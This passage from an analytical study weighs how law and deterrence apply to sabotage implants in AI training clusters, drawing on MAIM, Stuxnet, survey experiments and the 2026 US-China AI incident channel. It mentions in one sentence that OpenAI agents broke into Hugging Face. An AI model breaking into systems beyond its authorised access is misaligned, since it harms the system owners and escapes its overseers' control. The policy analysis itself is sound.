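The experts could not agree on whether merely installing a backdoor breaches sovereignty. How the device got there would matter. If a foreign agent entered a data center and installed it, most of them would probably have seen a breach, because the agent was acting on another state's territory without consent. That reasoning might not apply if a factory abroad added the device, since no agent need have entered the country.

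The experts thought that discovering a dormant device could justify force if the device amounted to an imminent armed attack. A logic bomb, which is code that goes off when certain conditions are met, could pass that test if the conditions were likely to occur. They compared it to mines laid in a shipping lane. For malware that needs a command from its owner, the answer depends on whether the owner has decided to attack. A state that has decided may have met the test of imminence, but one that is only acquiring the ability to attack later has not.

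An implant with an automatic trigger is legally more serious than one that waits for a signal, provided its payload could do enough damage. A circuit set to burn out the power supplies of any cluster above a certain size would be a little like a mine. The comparison doesn't hold for a circuit that only corrupts gradients, because the result would probably fall short of an armed attack.

### A spoiled training run

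Suppose the implant was activated and a company lost two months of training. The chips still work and nobody is hurt, but the company has wasted electricity and staff time, and its product will be late. Most governments would hesitate to call this a use of force. France has said it does not rule out using the term for an operation without physical effects, and the Dutch government said in 2019 that very serious financial or economic effects might qualify. One company's lost training run would probably not be serious enough for either government, though losses across a whole industry might be.

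Whether an implant breaches sovereignty is also uncertain. The experts disagreed about operations that only make a system behave differently. Many of them accepted that a loss of function could count as damage, particularly if someone has to replace physical parts to restore it. A victim's lawyers could argue that an altered chip is damaged in this sense, since its owner has to replace it. That argument is a bit strained, because the chip works normally except when the circuit interferes.

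To call the sabotage an intervention, the victim would have to show coercion. On a strict definition, the saboteur must be trying to make the victim's government do something or refrain from doing it, and sabotage can hardly pressure a government that does not know about it. Britain's attorney general described coercion more broadly in 2022, as depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely. A campaign to keep a country from developing advanced AI would fit that description quite well, so evidence of that aim would make a legal difference here. Sabotage for commercial advantage would be harder to describe this way.

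### Destroyed equipment and Stuxnet

If the implant burned out the servers, the closest precedent is Stuxnet. In the manual's first edition, published in 2013, a different but overlapping group of experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it had physically damaged centrifuges. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage made it one, unless the operation could be justified as anticipatory self-defense.

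The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. On that view, the disagreement would hardly matter, and Iran would have had a right to respond with force to an operation widely attributed to the United States. Iran did not publicly claim that right.

The table gives the likely classification of each implant and the strongest response the victim could plausibly defend. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as disabling a foreign server, that a victim may take to make the other state end a breach or pay compensation for it. They must be proportionate to the breach.

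| Implant | Likely classification | Strongest defensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Espionage, or a breach of sovereignty on the French view | Expulsions and sanctions; countermeasures if it is a breach |
| Spoiled a training run, no physical damage | Possible breach of sovereignty; intervention if coercive | Countermeasures |
| Destroyed equipment | Use of force; armed attack if large enough, or on the American view | Force in self-defense, if still necessary |

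The last condition is hard to meet. If engineers have removed the implant and nothing suggests another attack is coming, bombing the country suspected of planting it looks like punishment, which self-defense does not cover. A state also takes countermeasures at its own risk, because it is breaking the law itself if it has blamed the wrong country. An investigation that ends at an unexplained gap in the shipping records would be a poor basis for countermeasures.

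### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects, whatever the legal status of doing so. They argue that no great power would accept a rival's bid for an AI monopoly, because the rival might use the AI to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Any state that made such a bid would therefore have to assume that others would disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

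"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the possible moves as an escalation ladder. The first step is spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, which the paper compares to Stuxnet, and it includes degrading training runs and launching cyberattacks that make AI chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical strikes on them, and finally a wider conflict in which states threaten things unrelated to AI.

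The ladder puts theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying, presumably because weights would give the thief the rival's capability at once. A government that thought in terms of MAIM might react to an implant that copied weights about as strongly as to one that spoiled a training run, though most international lawyers would class the theft as espionage. For that government, the distinction between theft and sabotage, which this comparison has treated as basic, would matter less.

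Hendrycks and his co-authors do not think a country could make its data centers safe from attack. They argue that data centers above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and leave them open to insiders, hackers and sabotage during construction. They want states to keep the standoff stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

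Critics have mostly attacked the nuclear analogy. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argues that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practicing MAIM threatens to strike first at something a rival is still building. That is closer to preventive war than to deterrence, and it depends on both sides knowing how much progress would provoke a strike.

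Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, made a related argument the same year. Nuclear retaliation would reliably destroy a country, while sabotage of an AI project might fail or only delay it. Leaders who are unsure whether sabotage would work may also be unsure whether to fear it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state watching chips, buildings and electricity use could miss a better training method that needs less of all three. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many outsiders in this way with its model R1 in January 2025. The state could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and sabotage it.

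In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher share some of these doubts. They think a world of mutual sabotage is less likely than today's lightly regulated one to end in loss of control over AI, but more likely to end in war. They also point out that the arrangement requires an odd level of security at AI companies, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see in and interfere.

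Supporters can reply that sabotage is a form of self-defense if a rival's project threatens other countries' survival. The usual legal test for anticipatory self-defense comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that may produce a dangerous model next year, which its owner may never use against anyone, falls far short of that standard. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

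Some governments now interpret imminence more loosely and ask whether the threatened state would get another chance to act. That helps the supporters' case if an AI project could give its owner an unbeatable lead within weeks. A plea of necessity might suit them better, because it doesn't require the other state to have attacked or broken any rule. But the government would have to show that an essential interest was in grave and imminent danger and that it had no other way to avert the danger, and it would struggle to do so if it had never tried to negotiate. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, so it would help a government that planted a hidden circuit more than one that fired missiles.

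### Does a secret implant deter anyone?

Deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat, to know what conduct will trigger it, and to believe that it will be left alone if it avoids that conduct. An implant that nobody has found meets none of these conditions. Once it is found, the victim knows that the rival can reach its hardware, but engineers will remove the device, which ends that particular threat. The victim still doesn't know what provoked the rival or what it should stop doing.

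*Superintelligence Strategy* gives conflicting advice on this point. It recommends making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that no one misreads an attack. It also recommends attacks on training that leave few signs of intrusion, arguing that training is unpredictable enough to hide them and that the diplomatic fallout would be small. Such an attack can slow a rival, but a rival that mistakes it for an ordinary training failure won't learn from it that the attacker is ready to sabotage.

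States could announce a general readiness to sabotage but keep the particular devices secret, much as nuclear powers disclose that they have submarines but not where they are. That would solve part of the problem, but it would also make every ordinary spying device look more like sabotage, because officials who had read the announcement would start out expecting sabotage. In the earlier probability example, the starting figure for prevention would rise. A government that wanted to keep spying on its rival's clusters would therefore have a reason not to make the announcement.

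The saboteur could instead explain the implant after the victim finds it. Chinese officials may have done something like this at the 2024 Geneva meeting, if the Wall Street Journal's account of their remarks about Volt Typhoon is right. But a state that explains an implant more or less admits to planting it, and the victim has no particular reason to believe the explanation.

### Experiments and war games

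Nobody seems to have tested how officials or the public would react to an implant in an AI cluster. The closest evidence comes from studies of cyberattacks in general.

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to samples of American adults, varying whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. They report that people were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. If people cared only about effects, as American officials have often said they themselves do, the means should have made no difference.

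Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin doubted that the means of an attack were what mattered to public support for retaliation, and tested this in a survey experiment, *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023). They varied the means, the amount of damage, how certain the government was about who did it, and how long it took to find out. Support for retaliation was high regardless of the damage. The attack's covertness had the largest effect, and people were less eager to retaliate when it was unclear who was responsible. An implant found years after delivery, with no clear attacker, should therefore produce little public demand for retaliation, even though it is a physical object.

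Deaths seem to matter as well, and a spoiled training run doesn't kill anyone. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of terrorism, including lethal and non-lethal cyberattacks, and found strong support for retaliation only when the attack had killed people.

The war games more closely resemble how governments decide. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, some received a secret way to attack the rival's system, and the rest had both or neither.

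Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Some considered giving lower commanders or automatic systems the authority to launch, which risks accidents. Teams that had an exploit and trusted it were more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. If the same holds for AI hardware, the state that planted an implant could be more dangerous in a crisis than the state that found it, because its leaders might count on being able to cripple the other side.

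These results apply only partly to an implant in an AI cluster. Survey respondents read about an attack and its consequences, whereas officials who found an implant would be arguing about whether there had been an attack at all. The respondents were also members of the public, most of them American, rather than government officials. The war game concerned nuclear command systems, whose failure could leave a country without its deterrent within minutes, and an AI cluster is much less urgent. Most importantly, no participants in any of the studies were told that the attacker was trying to keep their country permanently behind. The studies are decent evidence that bloodless, deniable sabotage would not produce an immediate demand for war, but poor evidence about what a government would do over the following year if it believed its future was at stake.

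### Fear of permanent inferiority

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists as one danger that states will go to war to stop a rival from building artificial general intelligence if they believe it would let the rival dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is especially plausible if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The usual reference is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

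A much simplified version of the reasoning can be written down. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 1 in total. One of them expects to end up with a share *a* if it acts against its rival now, and a share *b* if it waits until the rival is stronger. Acting costs it *c*. It should act if

*a* − *b* > *c*.

Suppose a state would lose 0.4 by going to war and 0.02 by hidden sabotage (both numbers are made up). If it expects its share to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, it would lose 0.1 by waiting, so sabotage is worth it and war is not. If it expects its share to fall to almost nothing, both are worth it.

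A victim that finds a preventive implant learns that its rival thinks the loss it wants to prevent would be worse than the consequences of sabotage, but not that the rival would accept war to prevent it. The victim could understandably mistake the implant for proof that the rival is desperate enough to bomb data centers, because sabotage and bombing appear on the same published escalation ladder.

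More worryingly, a victim that expects the sabotage to continue has to lower its estimate of *b*, the share it will have if it does nothing. A trailing country that already suspects its rival of wanting to hold it down forever would lower it the most. On December 1, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood this, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An American circuit in a Chinese training cluster, designed only to spoil models, would make that assurance very hard to believe.

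A victim in this position could respond without attacking anyone, by hiding its training runs, moving them to military sites, keeping its suppliers secret, and speeding up its work. After the 2021 explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to a higher level, although it probably had other reasons too. A country that rushes its AI work in secret is also likely to spend less time on safety, which would give its rival more reason for the fear that led to the sabotage.

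A government would also have strong reasons for restraint. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a strike that he said might have killed 150 people, because it was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing a training run would seem even easier to accept without retaliation.

Leaders can more easily do little about a discovery if they keep it secret. Austin Carson shows in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes help to hide each other's covert operations so that neither comes under pressure to escalate. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American pilots but did not make it public. Officials could keep an implant secret in the same way, but American AI companies may not be able to do so for long. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a cybersecurity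 incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

Doubt about who planted an implant is another reason for restraint. Suppose officials are 72 percent sure that an implant was preventive, as in the earlier example, and 80 percent sure which country planted it. If the two judgments are independent, the officials can be only about 58 percent sure of both. That could be enough to expel diplomats, but destroying a foreign data center on that basis would be reckless.

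A preventive reading looks less dangerous than a wartime reading in the first few days, because no blackout or invasion seems imminent and the government has time to investigate. It may well be more dangerous over the following months. A government can reduce the threat to its water supply by removing malware from its networks, but removing implants from a cluster does not change a rival's belief that the government's AI must not succeed.

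### Could the incident channel carry the complaint?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a new forum on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, which sounds well suited to this problem. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the forum, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the channel and says the agreement was reached during President Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI" for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, and neither statement defines an incident.

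The proposal as first reported was narrower than its name suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each side would warn the other about rogue AI and would tell it if one of its own autonomous systems did something that could look like an attack. Such a warning would have been useful if the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

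Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A complaint about an implant would instead come from the victim, who would be asking the suspected culprit about deliberate tampering with a chip. As of mid-November, there was no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

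Outside experts differ somewhat on what the channel would cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution includes deliberate attacks that use AI. An implant is a deliberate attack *on* AI, so including it would mean stretching her category. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, and a ruined training run might qualify if the loss were large enough.

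One case would fit fairly well. If an implant corrupted a model unnoticed and the finished model then did something dangerous abroad, the owner's government would have an incident involving its own model to report, and it could mention the implant in the same message.

The organization of the talks is another obstacle. The first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American proposal for an alert system left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A complaint about a tampered American chip would bring those controls back into the discussion, since Beijing would ask whether the tampering was a way of enforcing them. The officials in charge, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, mainly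 handle economic policy, and neither runs an intelligence service.

A victim would also have to decide how much evidence to reveal. Without any, its accusation would not be taken seriously, but the culprit would learn from photographs and serial numbers which device had been found, and perhaps how. The Chinese owner of a smuggled server would also be revealing that it had one. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

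An earlier hotline carried a complaint of this kind. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up to exchange notices about missiles, for messages about cyber incidents. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but went on denying responsibility. A hotline can do little more than deliver a message, and the other side may refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was for spying, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

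UDN reported that the next AI talks would take place on November 27, again under the trade mechanism, but no outcome seems to have become public by early December. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

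The military channels are older and more active. The Korea Times reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, mostly between ships and aircraft. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. Military officials would understand a complaint about sabotage better than trade negotiators would, but an AI company's broken chip is not an obvious subject for them either.

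Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. If an implant were found, it would help if they had at least agreed that hardware tampering counts as an incident and that asking about it is not yet an accusation. Without that agreement, the victim would probably raise the matter through an intelligence service or a leader's personal envoy, as governments usually do when they don't want to put something in writing.
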